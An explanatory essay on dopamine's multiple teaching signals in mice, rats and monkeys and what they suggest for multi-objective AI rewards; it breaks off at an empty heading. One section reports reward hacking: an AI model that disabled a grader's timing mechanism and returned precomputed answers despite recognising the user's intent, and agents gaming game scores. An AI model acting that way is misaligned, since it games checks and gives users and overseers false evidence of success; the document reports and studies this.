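# Multiple teaching signals in the brain as a model for multi-objective and vector-valued AI reward

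## Rewards, predictions and teaching signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and after each action it receives a *reward*, usually a single number that measures how good the outcome was. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward over time. Animals also learn from the consequences of their actions, and since the 1990s neuroscientists have used the mathematics of reinforcement learning to explain why certain cells in the midbrain fire when a monkey gets a sip of juice.

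Later recordings complicated that match. The brain appears to use several *teaching signals*, which change what a learner later does or predicts, whether or not they represent reward. Most artificial agents still learn from a single number. Whether AI designers would benefit from using several signals too depends on a few ideas that neuroscience and AI share.

### Policy, value and critic

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses the example of a rat looking for food in a maze to show why improving a policy is difficult. A wrong turn may have no bad effect until many steps later, when the rat reaches a dead end. By then the rat has made a dozen choices, and it can't tell from the dead end alone which one was the mistake.

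One way out is to score each state by what tends to follow it. The *return* from time t is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately and as 7.29 if it comes three steps later. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. A junction next to the food has a high value even though the junction itself has no food.

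The agent could learn values by waiting until the end of each trial and adding up what it got, but it would then have to remember which of its estimates to correct. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals, on average, the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that comes after. Any gap between the two is an error that the agent can use immediately:

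δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected. The agent then moves its old estimate a little way towards the new one, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is a small learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on, there is a pause, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and start all values at zero. On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when it arrives, and the value of the pause rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second trial the step from the light to the pause produces a small error before any juice arrives, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, so the value of the light starts to rise too. After many trials the pause is worth 1 and the light 0.9, and the juice causes no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now comes when the light goes on, because nothing predicts the light. If the experimenter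 withholds the juice, δ at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The *critic* is the part of a learning system that estimates future reward and supplies this error. In many designs a second part, the actor, holds the policy, and the same δ trains both. The critic uses δ to correct its estimate, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat an action when a positive δ follows it.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

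A small population of midbrain neurons releases the chemical dopamine over wide areas of the brain. In the recordings that Schultz and his co-authors reviewed, monkeys learned to get fruit juice by touching a lever when a light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired the burst at the light and did not respond to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice was due, although that was more than a second after the light and no other event marked the moment. The responses to unexpected, expected and missing juice match the three cases in the arithmetic above.

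Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had proposed a year earlier that brief changes in dopamine firing encode δ, the *reward prediction error*. Two further observations favoured the idea that dopamine neurons broadcast a single number. Different neurons responded in much the same way, and they responded similarly to apple and juice.

Recordings alone could not establish that dopamine causes learning. Later experiments made dopamine neurons sensitive to light so that they could be switched on and off. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. Mice will learn to press a lever that does nothing except activate their dopamine neurons, and some keep pressing even when each press also shocks their feet. Suppressing the same neurons can make a mouse avoid the place where the suppression happens.

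The main target of these neurons is the *striatum*, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions. It receives input from the cortex and thalamus about what the animal senses and does. Bech and colleagues describe how dopamine changes the strength of those inputs. One class of striatal neuron has a receptor called D1. If an input and a D1 neuron have just been active together and dopamine then rises, the connection between them gets stronger. In slices of brain tissue, the dopamine could arrive up to a second late and still have this effect, which matters because rewards come after the actions that earn them. When an expected reward fails to come, the fall in dopamine appears to help strengthen the inputs to another class of neuron, which has D2 receptors.

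In one series of experiments, thirsty mice learned to lick a spout whenever a whisker moved. In trained mice, activating D1 neurons in the relevant part of the striatum triggered licking even when the whisker wasn't touched, but activating D2 neurons did not. This suggests that the striatum holds something close to a policy and that dopamine revises it.

The striatum may also supply the prediction used to compute the error. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on mouse experiments from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Stimulating D1 neurons produced a burst in dopamine neurons, followed by a delayed inhibition. The circuit in effect subtracts its input a moment earlier from its current input, which is roughly the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the formula. Even mice that had not yet learned anything showed this response.

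The classic account has serious critics. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a rival theory, from Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues, in which dopamine prompts the animal to look back for the cause of a meaningful event. By their count, it predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all 11 of their experiments. Another group replied that prediction-error models, suitably adjusted, can explain most of the same data. Namboodiri told Mesa that the new circuit results do not rule out the rival theory. Some other dopamine signals, including those for movement and threat, also do not fit the classic account in any simple way. Prediction error remains a good description of much dopamine activity, but not all of it.

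### Several rewards, several predictions, several errors

Schultz and his co-authors already saw a limit to broadcasting a single number. An animal that cannot tell what caused a change in the signal may, they wrote, "learn to approach food when it is actually thirsty". They thought realistic behaviour would need signals with many components. Those components could be any of three things, which discussions of the brain and of AI often fail to distinguish.

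A learner may have *several rewards*. Instead of one number per step it gets a list, a *vector-valued reward*, with one *reward channel* for each objective. Take a program that answers questions, with one channel for correctness and one for brevity. Standard training methods need a single number, so the designer applies a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns several channels into one. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

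r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Suppose a reward gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2. A long, careful answer that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity gets 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. A terse answer that scores 0.7 and 1.0 gets 0.56 + 0.20, which is also 0.76. A learner that receives only the total cannot tell the two answers apart. With equal weights, the long answer would get 0.55 and the terse one 0.85. Researchers dispute how much a single reward number can express in principle, but here the sum discards the separate scores, which a designer might later want.

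A learner may instead have *several predictions* about the world. A rat can know where the walls of the maze are and how long the food usually takes to appear, but want only the food. These predictions may make it a much better forager, but they do not give it additional goals.

Finally, a learner may have *several errors* that all serve one reward. Suppose a critic builds its value estimate from two parts, V = V₁ + V₂, the first using what the animal sees and the second using where it is. Credit half of the reward to each part, and each has its own error:

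δ₁ = r/2 + γV₁(s′) − V₁(s)
δ₂ = r/2 + γV₂(s′) − V₂(s)

The two errors can differ from moment to moment, but they add up to the ordinary δ. Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues have proposed something similar for the brain. Each dopamine neuron has "its own narrow window on the world", as The Transmitter describes it, but the population as a whole can still carry a complete prediction error. A modelling study, *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, suggests that even the broad, unspecific dopamine projection to the striatum could in principle deliver a usable error with many components. Its simulations don't establish whether the striatum uses such an error. Even if it does, a vector of errors would not be the same as a vector of rewards.

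Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the other two. If one group of dopamine neurons responds to a visual cue and another to movement, the animal might have two objectives, or it might have one objective and a critic in two parts. It is also hard to tell from behaviour, since an animal that turns from food to water as it gets thirsty could be following a single reward that depends on its bodily state. The designer of an AI system can check the code for the number of reward channels, but researchers have to infer the number in an animal. Likewise, if extra predictions help an artificial agent learn faster, we cannot conclude that extra rewards would give it better goals.

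### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

This matters for AI because agents trained on a single number sometimes do things nobody wanted. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, repeatedly catching fire and ramming other boats. Without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

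Unlike that agent, which had no idea what a boat race was, language models can cheat at a task even when they can tell that the user wants something else. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write fast code, returned the correct answer that the grading program had already computed and disabled the mechanism that would have measured the true running time. Asked afterwards whether the plan followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR uses the term "reward hacking" loosely, as most people now do, since a model earns no reward during a test; the cheating is presumably a habit from training. How often it happens depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.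 *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026) still treated reward hacking as a central problem for autonomous agents.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, and it can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in training, and the agent had learned to go right because it was easier.

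An agent may persist in a mistake even when it can observe the poor reward that results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, although it could observe its past reward.

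The two failures need different remedies. A second reward channel for finishing the race would probably have got the boat out of the lagoon. In CoinRun, a second channel would not help if it also gave reward only at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by varying the training levels, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), built an agent that turned back for a misplaced coin after further learning in the new levels without any reward information from them.

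More signals, then, do not automatically mean better goals. Designers can keep signals apart in several ways: using separate critics, letting the agent reweight values, limiting some quantities while maximising others, and training on many rewards at once. The first question is whether any of these gives an AI system more *goal robustness* than a single reward number does. A system with goal robustness keeps pursuing the intended goal when its situation or the pressure to score well changes. The second question is whether the brain's many teaching signals, some of which may be objectives and others only aids to learning, are a sound reason to expect such an improvement.

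## Dopamine signals for actions, novelty and information

Some dopamine neurons fire when an animal moves, whether or not a reward follows. One theory holds that they compare what the animal has just done with what it usually does in the same situation. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

action prediction error = 1 − p(a | s)

Here a is the action just taken, and p(a | s) is how strongly the animal's past behaviour predicts that action in state s. Suppose a mouse has turned left half the times it heard a high tone. If it turns left again, the error is 0.5. Once it turns left nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1. The error doesn't depend on whether the mouse gets a drink. A learner that uses this error to strengthen the link between the tone and the turn will form a habit, and the error will shrink as the habit gets stronger.

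### Learning to repeat an action

The best evidence for such a signal comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to tell sounds apart. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones between 5 and 40 kilohertz. To get water, it had to go to one side port if most of the tones were low and to the other if most were high.

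The mice needed the tail of the striatum for this task. Silencing it with a drug impaired expert mice's performance, but silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region nearer the midline, did not. Destroying the tail of the striatum before training slowed learning and lowered the mice's final performance. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project there had the same effects, although those mice moved between the ports as quickly as normal ones.

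The team then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the tail and in the ventral striatum, the lower front part, where dopamine behaves most like a reward prediction error. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a reward came and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, it barely changed at the outcome but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and rose more for larger turns. Leaving out the sound made no significant difference.

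The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum shrank as the mice learned, even after the analysis allowed for changes in speed and turning angle, so it did not reflect movement alone. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice to the same sound the time before. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the familiar turn produced more dopamine in the tail, presumably because the noise did not predict the turn. In the ventral striatum, the response to the noise was smaller than the response to the old sound, as expected of a reward prediction error when a cue predicts less reward. An unexpectedly large or small drink changed the ventral signal but had no significant effect on the tail signal.

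To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mouse left the central port. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice they had been making when the light came on. The light did not alter the choice on the trial when it was delivered, so it seems to have affected learning rather than simply pushing the mice to one side. The same stimulation at the moment of the outcome had no effect. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it did not work as a reward or a punishment. Mice were also more likely to repeat their choice, and followed a more similar path, after a larger natural release of dopamine in the tail. These last two analyses used only four and six mice.

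The team's computer model shows that a system that only repeats its own actions cannot discover which ones are rewarded. The model combined an actor and a critic, trained by reward prediction errors, with a controller trained only by action prediction errors. Alone, the controller never learned the task. It began by choosing left and right at random, so it strengthened both links equally and kept choosing at random. The actor and critic could learn alone, but the full model learned faster. At first, only reward drove learning. Once reward had made one response to a sound more common than the other, the action prediction errors strengthened the common response further.

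In a version of the model where the actor's weights decayed when reward errors were small, the second controller gradually took over without a separate mechanism for choosing between the two. If mice work this way, silencing the tail should affect choices only late in training. Early in training, silencing either class of output neuron in the tail had no significant effect on choices, and the effects grew steadily once the mice got more than 65 per cent of trials right.

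Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that this arrangement protects well-established responses from short-term fluctuations in reward. Monkeys retain associations in the corresponding brain region for more than 100 days without reinforcement. The drawback is that such habits adapt slowly when they stop producing reward. The action prediction error strengthens whatever the animal already tends to do, so it relies on earlier learning from reward to have established actions worth repeating. This does not mean that the animal is trying to make its own actions predictable.

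The evidence that dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflects actions is stronger than the evidence that it does not respond to reward. The researchers excluded eight mice because recordings aimed at the tail showed reward responses, which suggested that the fibres had missed it. They checked the fibre positions in six of these mice by microscopy. But *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) had found that dopamine in the tail does respond to water. The tail also responds to threats, possibly through a separate population of dopamine neurons, so two recordings from the region may measure different mixtures of cells.

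### Heading towards a goal

In 2026 Mark Howe's laboratory at Boston University described a dopamine signal in mice that depends on where the animal is going, whereas an action prediction error depends on what it usually does. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, when a visual cue appeared, striatal dopamine increased if the mouse was moving towards its goal and decreased if it was moving away. The change was larger at higher speeds. The researchers call this signal a trajectory error.

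Simultaneous recordings from many sites throughout the striatum showed that the trajectory signals and the familiar value signals overlapped, but varied along different directions in the tissue and occurred at different moments. The neurons that receive them could therefore, in principle, tell them apart. We don't yet know how those neurons use the trajectory signals. Howe's group is now manipulating these signals to find out whether they contribute to learning, to steering in the moment, or to both.

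An ordinary reward prediction error may explain the signal. If a mouse sometimes heads the wrong way, each step in the right direction makes reward more likely than it was a moment earlier, which would produce a positive error. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* (Farrell, Lak and Saleem, 2022) reports dopamine activity that climbed as mice ran along a virtual corridor towards a reward. A standard value-learning model that had to infer its position could reproduce this activity. The newsletter Neuroglobe, a weaker source, reports that trajectory errors also emerged in reinforcement learning simulations, but only when the simulated state combined position, velocity and sensory cues. If that is right, trajectory errors could still derive from reward, even though they differ from the usual value signals in where and when they occur.

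### Errors about events that carry no reward

That sort of explanation is harder to give when no reward is expected. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats pairs of sounds without giving them any food. Sound A always came before B, and C before D. Later, B came with food and D did not. In a final test, the rats heard A and C again. Normal rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although A had never come with food. They had evidently learned that A leads to B before either sound was linked to food, and later combined this with what they learned about B and food.

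The researchers recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and in the dorsomedial striatum. Every sound produced a dopamine peak at first. The peaks shrank with repetition, and those to B and D, which the preceding sounds predicted, shrank faster and further.

The team ran two further experiments, recording only in the nucleus accumbens. In the first, with five new rats, they reversed the order of the sounds, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once. Habituation cannot explain this, because the rats had already heard those sounds many times. In the second, with another six rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine rose again, this time over a few seconds, even though a second sound still followed each first one. The response therefore depended on which sound the rat expected. When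 the team introduced food, dopamine at the same sites behaved as a standard reward prediction error.

Costa and colleagues think it unlikely that these are reward errors, though they would be if a new sound were mildly rewarding in itself. Animals will not learn a new response just to hear cues trained in this way, and if A and C had been rewards, the responses to them should have grown during training, as the response to the food cue did. The causal evidence comes from earlier experiments, in which researchers switched dopamine neurons on and off and found that their activity is both necessary and sufficient for learning that one neutral cue follows another. Those experiments could not establish whether dopamine carried an error or merely permitted learning. The recordings show the pattern of an error, but one result did not fit. In the final test, normal rats searched more during A than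 C, yet their dopamine responses to the two sounds were similar.

A dopamine burst that signals only that something unexpected has happened would not identify the event for the rest of the brain. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, looked for that information in 30 neurons, probably dopamine neurons, from seven rats. The rats drank grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally, and the experimenters sometimes changed the flavour without warning. Individual neurons fired more after a change but did not distinguish between the two flavours, whereas the pattern of firing across the whole group distinguished them as early as 175 milliseconds after the drop arrived. It did so only in the early trials after a change, while the flavour was still unexpected, so the neurons were not simply encoding taste.

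The same paper includes brain scans of people who received an unexpected sweet or savoury smell. A classifier identified the smell from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results are all correlational, and none of the experiments tested whether other brain areas use the pattern. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) again found, in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, that rat dopamine neurons respond both to extra drops and to changed flavours. The flavour responses depended on the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, two areas that represent a reward's specific features.

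Errors of this kind could improve an animal's knowledge of which events follow which, without adding to what it wants. Some theorists connect these errors with successor representations, which are learned predictions of the states an animal will visit. The knowledge may become useful later, as it did for the rats once B was paired with food.

### Novelty and advance information

New events are surprising by definition, but they might also be attractive. An influential theory holds that dopamine neurons respond to a new cue as though it will turn out to be valuable, which encourages the animal to investigate. Menegas and colleagues tested this by giving mice unfamiliar odours. Dopamine rose strongly in the tail of the striatum, where, in mice new to the task, an odour that came before water at first produced a larger response than unexpected water did. In the ventral striatum, dopamine did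 not respond to a new odour even on its first presentation, and a response developed only after about two weeks of pairing the odour with water. If the novelty response reflected optimism about reward, it should have appeared in the ventral striatum, where dopamine most reliably signals reward errors.

The dopamine response in the tail of the striatum faded as the odours became familiar, but it faded less when the odour predicted an unpleasant puff of air than when it predicted nothing. Based on these results and the tail's responses to water, air puffs and a quiet tone, Menegas and colleagues described the tail as signalling salience, or how much an event deserves attention. Costa and colleagues found that new sounds also produced clear dopamine peaks in the nucleus accumbens of rats, which conflicts with Menegas and colleagues' conclusion that novelty signals are confined to the tail. The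 reason for the disagreement is unclear because the studies differ in species, the senses involved and how they measured dopamine.

Novelty could also influence choice without being a reward. In a model by Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, the two classes of striatal neuron together learn both the average reward from an action, Q, and how widely its rewards vary, S. Because dopamine excites one class and inhibits the other, the circuit's preference for an action, leaving out random noise, works out as:

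T = Q + λDS

where D is the brief rise in dopamine caused by novelty and λ is a constant. Suppose a familiar option has Q = 6 and causes no novelty response, so T is 6. A new option has Q = 5, S = 2 and D = 1, and λ is 1, so T is 7 and the animal tries it. When D has fallen to 0.4, T is 5.8 and the animal goes back to the familiar option. Novelty changes the choice here, but it never enters the reward. The model assigns the signal to the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, however, which is where Menegas's group saw no novelty response.

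Advance information is a stronger candidate for a separate reward. In work published from 2009 onwards, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let macaques choose between targets that did not affect how much water they would get. As *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes, one target always led to a cue that revealed whether the reward would be large or small, a second did so half the time, and a third never did. The monkeys preferred targets that led to an informative cue more often.

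The researchers also recorded from the lateral habenula, a small structure that helps control dopamine neurons. Its neurons responded differently to the same informative cue depending on whether the monkey had been sure of getting one. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka called this an *information prediction error* and concluded that animals value information for its own sake. A later review, *To know or not to know?*, cites further work by Bromberg-Martin, Ilya Monosov and others as evidence that dopamine neurons encode the value of information as well as the value of food and water. Monkeys and people both want information more when they are more uncertain.

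*The value of what's to come* offers an explanation of the preference that doesn't treat information as a reward. In its model, people value looking forward to a reward as well as the reward itself, and a pleasant surprise, which an informative cue provides, increases the value of looking forward. The model needs only one prediction error, calculated on the reward and the anticipation together, and the paper reports a matching signal in the human midbrain. On this view, an animal wants good news about its reward. These recordings can't establish which of the two accounts is correct, and they don't show that dopamine causes the preference.

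### One reward, many different neurons

A more general objection is that many kinds of response need not imply many kinds of error. Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the ventral striatum, while mice ran along a virtual corridor. Towers appeared on both sides, and a mouse earned a drink by turning at the end towards the side with more towers. Along the corridor, the neurons responded to different things, including towers on one side, position and movement, but nearly all of them responded similarly to the reward. According to The Transmitter, when Engelhard brought these confusing data to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, Daw first advised him to fit them to the standard reward-error model.

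The *feature-specific error model*, which Witten, in *The organization of the basal ganglia*, presents as joint work with Rachel Lee and Daw, extends the idea of a critic in two parts to many neurons, which still serve a single reward. The brain describes the current state with n features, φ₁ to φₙ, and adds up their weighted contributions to get the value:

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

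Each dopamine neuron gets an equal share of the reward but sees the change in only one feature:

δᵢ = r/n + wᵢ[γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s)]

As with the critic in two parts, the separate errors add up to the ordinary reward prediction error.

In an example with two features and γ = 1, the first feature has weight 0.4 and goes from 0 to 1 when a tower appears on the right. The second has weight 0.1, tracks position, and goes from 0.5 to 0.6 over the same step. No reward has come yet, so the first neuron's error is 0.4 and the second's is 0.01. An experimenter would conclude that the first is a visual neuron. But when a reward of 1 arrives, each neuron receives 0.5 of it.

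The model predicts varied responses in the corridor and uniform responses at the reward, and neurons that each served a different reward should not behave like that. Responses to the towers provided a finer test. A tower makes a correct choice more likely if it is on the side that is already ahead and less likely if it is on the other side. In the mice, neurons that responded to towers on one side responded much more when the tower confirmed the evidence so far, whereas neurons that simply detected towers would respond equally in both cases. Anatomy also favours the model, because a single dopamine axon branches so widely in the striatum that many separate channels for different errors seem implausible.

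Other dopamine signals that seemed mixed have turned out to be compatible with reward prediction errors. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, found similar dopamine activity in three striatal regions during a decision task. A temporal-difference error could account for this activity, although it appeared to combine value, confidence and feedback. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, defend a revised idea of prediction error against the objection that dopamine also responds to sensory and motor events.

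Some findings are hard to explain this way. In *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019) tried to explain movement signals in the dorsomedial striatum as reward errors tied to particular actions, but had to abandon the explanation because the signals tracked movement direction separately from the reward error. The action errors reported by Greenstreet's group are also hard to reconcile with the feature-specific model, which predicts that every neuron should respond to reward. It is also unclear how the model could account for errors about a neutral sound, since its features matter only through their contribution to expected reward.

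Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, showed mice striped patterns before any training or reward. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to patterns on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. The response did not weaken over 25 presentations, so it probably did not signal novelty. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side, and stimulating these dopamine inputs when such a pattern appeared improved performance on it.

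By contrast, *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* found that altering dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area affected learning when it changed the error after the outcome, but not when it changed the predicted value at the cue. The visual response could be one feature's share of the reward error, but only if that feature's weight is above zero before the animal has experienced any reward. The response would then be a built-in bias about what to learn from, not a goal.

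In Witten's proposed compromise, variation among neurons that project to the same region reflects the features that describe the state, while variation between projections reflects different kinds of error, such as errors about reward, punishment and action. This fits the contrast between the ventral striatum and the tail, but it fits less well with Costa's results, in which reward errors and errors about neutral sounds appeared at the same sites. The proposal is hard to test with the usual recording method because an optical fibre in the striatum averages over many axons, and averaging the feature-specific errors gives the ordinary reward error. Fibres can therefore reveal differences between regions but hide most of the variation within one.

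The evidence sorts the signals roughly as follows.

| Signal | Where researchers found it | Causal evidence | Most likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action prediction error | Tail of the striatum | Stimulation makes mice repeat a choice | An error about the animal's own actions |
| Trajectory error | Throughout the striatum | None yet | An error, possibly derived from reward |
| Error about a neutral cue or a flavour | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens, dorsomedial striatum | Dopamine is needed for cue-to-cue learning, but perhaps not as an error | An error that improves predictions about the world |
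| Novelty response | Tail in mice, nucleus accumbens in rats | None in these studies | Undecided between surprise, salience and a bonus for exploring |
| Response to advance information | Midbrain and lateral habenula | None in these studies | Undecided between a separate reward and part of the value of anticipation |
| Varied responses to towers and position | Ventral tegmental area | Not specific to this model | Parts of a single reward error |

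A useful test of whether something is a reward is whether animals will give anything up for it. Mice showed no preference for a place where they received dopamine in the tail of the striatum, which counts against action errors as an objective. The test gives no clear answer for novelty, since animals approach new things in some situations and avoid them in others. The evidence is strongest for information. Birds, for example, will accept less food to learn sooner whether food is coming, although they might do this because they enjoy anticipating the food.

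## Threat signals and how far they override reward

A thirsty mouse will often go without water rather than walk past a strange object that might hurt it. How readily it gives up the water depends on dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the region where Greenstreet's group found action prediction errors. Several other laboratories think dopamine there signals danger. If they are right, the brain has a teaching signal for an objective other than reward, and it needs some way to choose an action when danger and reward conflict.

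### Learning to stay away

In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) let mice choose between two ports that both gave water. When one port also delivered a puff of air or a bitter taste, or gave less water than the other, normal mice learned to favour the other port. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, mice no longer shifted away from the air puff, but they still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller drink. In recordings, air puffs and loud sounds also produced strong dopamine responses in the tail, while bitter tastes and missing rewards did not.

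In *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) describe an experiment in which their team used light to activate dopamine neurons while a mouse drank from one of two ports. Activating the neurons that supply the ventral striatum made the mouse choose that port more often, while activating those that supply the tail of the striatum made it choose the other port.

A mouse that meets a new object normally darts up to it and retreats repeatedly, often for more than ten minutes. Mice without dopamine input to the tail of the striatum began the same way, but after a few minutes they stayed much longer beside the object on each visit. They therefore needed the signal to stay cautious, but not for their first cautious reaction. Stimulating the same neurons made normal mice wary of a familiar object, and the wariness outlasted the stimulation, which is consistent with dopamine acting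 as a teaching signal.

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida call the signal a *threat prediction error*. It works much like a reward prediction error, except that it starts high for anything new, before the animal knows whether the thing is dangerous, and doesn't dip when an expected threat fails to arrive. Suppose a sound predicts an air puff with a strength of 0.8 and no puff comes. An ordinary prediction error would be −0.8, and the prediction would weaken. In the tail the error is roughly zero, so the prediction lasts longer. This bias may be useful, since an animal that forgets a predator too quickly may be killed. A separate learning system can have its own starting values and learning rate, which would be hard to arrange if every outcome went into one total.

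### A monster near the water

Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, tested what happens when a mouse has to face a threat to get a reward. A thirsty mouse began each trial in a dim shelter at one end of a 90-centimetre box. When a door opened, it could walk 40 centimetres to a spout and get a drop of water. In some sessions, a large dinosaur mask faced it from the far end. When the mouse came within about 10 centimetres of the spout, the mask lunged forward and drew back repeatedly, with a 120-decibel Godzilla roar, until the mouse returned to the shelter. The mask never hurt the mouse. Each session had ten trials, and sessions with and without the mask alternated.

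On the first trial with the monster, all 24 mice came close enough to set it off, and most then failed to reach the water. During the rest of that session they turned back earlier and earlier, often before the monster moved, because they had learned that the sight of it signaled a threat. A motionless monster had little effect on mice that had never seen it move, but mice that had seen it move the day before usually stayed away.

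Over the next two monster sessions the mice drank more often. They still decided against approaching about as often as before, but when they set off the monster, they were more likely to carry on to the water. They also continued to return to the shelter sooner after crossing the line that triggered the monster than they did in sessions without it.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged. The rise was larger in mice that avoided the monster more, with a correlation of 0.69 across 19 animals. Within each mouse, it was larger on trials when the mouse failed to drink. The dopamine response shrank as the sessions went on. A mask 18 centimetres tall produced a strong response, but a toy 3 centimetres tall did not, and the mice avoided the toy much less.

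Six mice without dopamine input to the tail reached the water on their first trial with the monster. Without the monster, they drank as often as normal mice did. Mice given a drug that raises dopamine levels in the tail often avoided even the small toy. Dopamine affected the first encounter in these experiments, whereas in the 2018 experiments it had affected only later ones. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that a mouse has to estimate how dangerous a moving object is, while an air puff in the eye needs no interpretation.

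The two classes of striatal neuron have opposite roles in this task. Mice without D1 neurons in the tail avoided the monster less from the first day. Mice without D2 neurons avoided it normally on the first day but did not improve. On later days, when normal mice were drinking more, these mice were still turning back. In the simplest account of these results, the tendency to avoid depends on the difference between the two:

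avoidance = D1 activity − D2 activity

Dopamine increases avoidance in two ways, by strengthening the responses of D1 neurons and by restraining D2 neurons. In mice that had lost the dopamine input, activating either D1 or D2 receptors with a drug was enough to restore avoidance. A high dose of the D2 drug also stopped avoidance from declining over the following sessions. Removing D2 neurons slightly increased avoidance, whereas a rival account predicts a decrease. In that account, the two types of neuron cooperate, with D2 neurons suppressing whatever would compete with the chosen action.

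Watabe-Uchida said in Harvard University's *Avoid or ignore?* that the mice learned to balance safety against necessity rather than simply suppressing their fear. Their fast escapes support this. These escapes are weaker evidence that the tail of the striatum keeps a record of the threat, because mice without dopamine input to the tail escaped just as quickly. Some other part of the brain must have recognised the monster. D1 activity did not fall significantly over the sessions, which is at least consistent with a lasting record in the tail.

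### When the alarm fades

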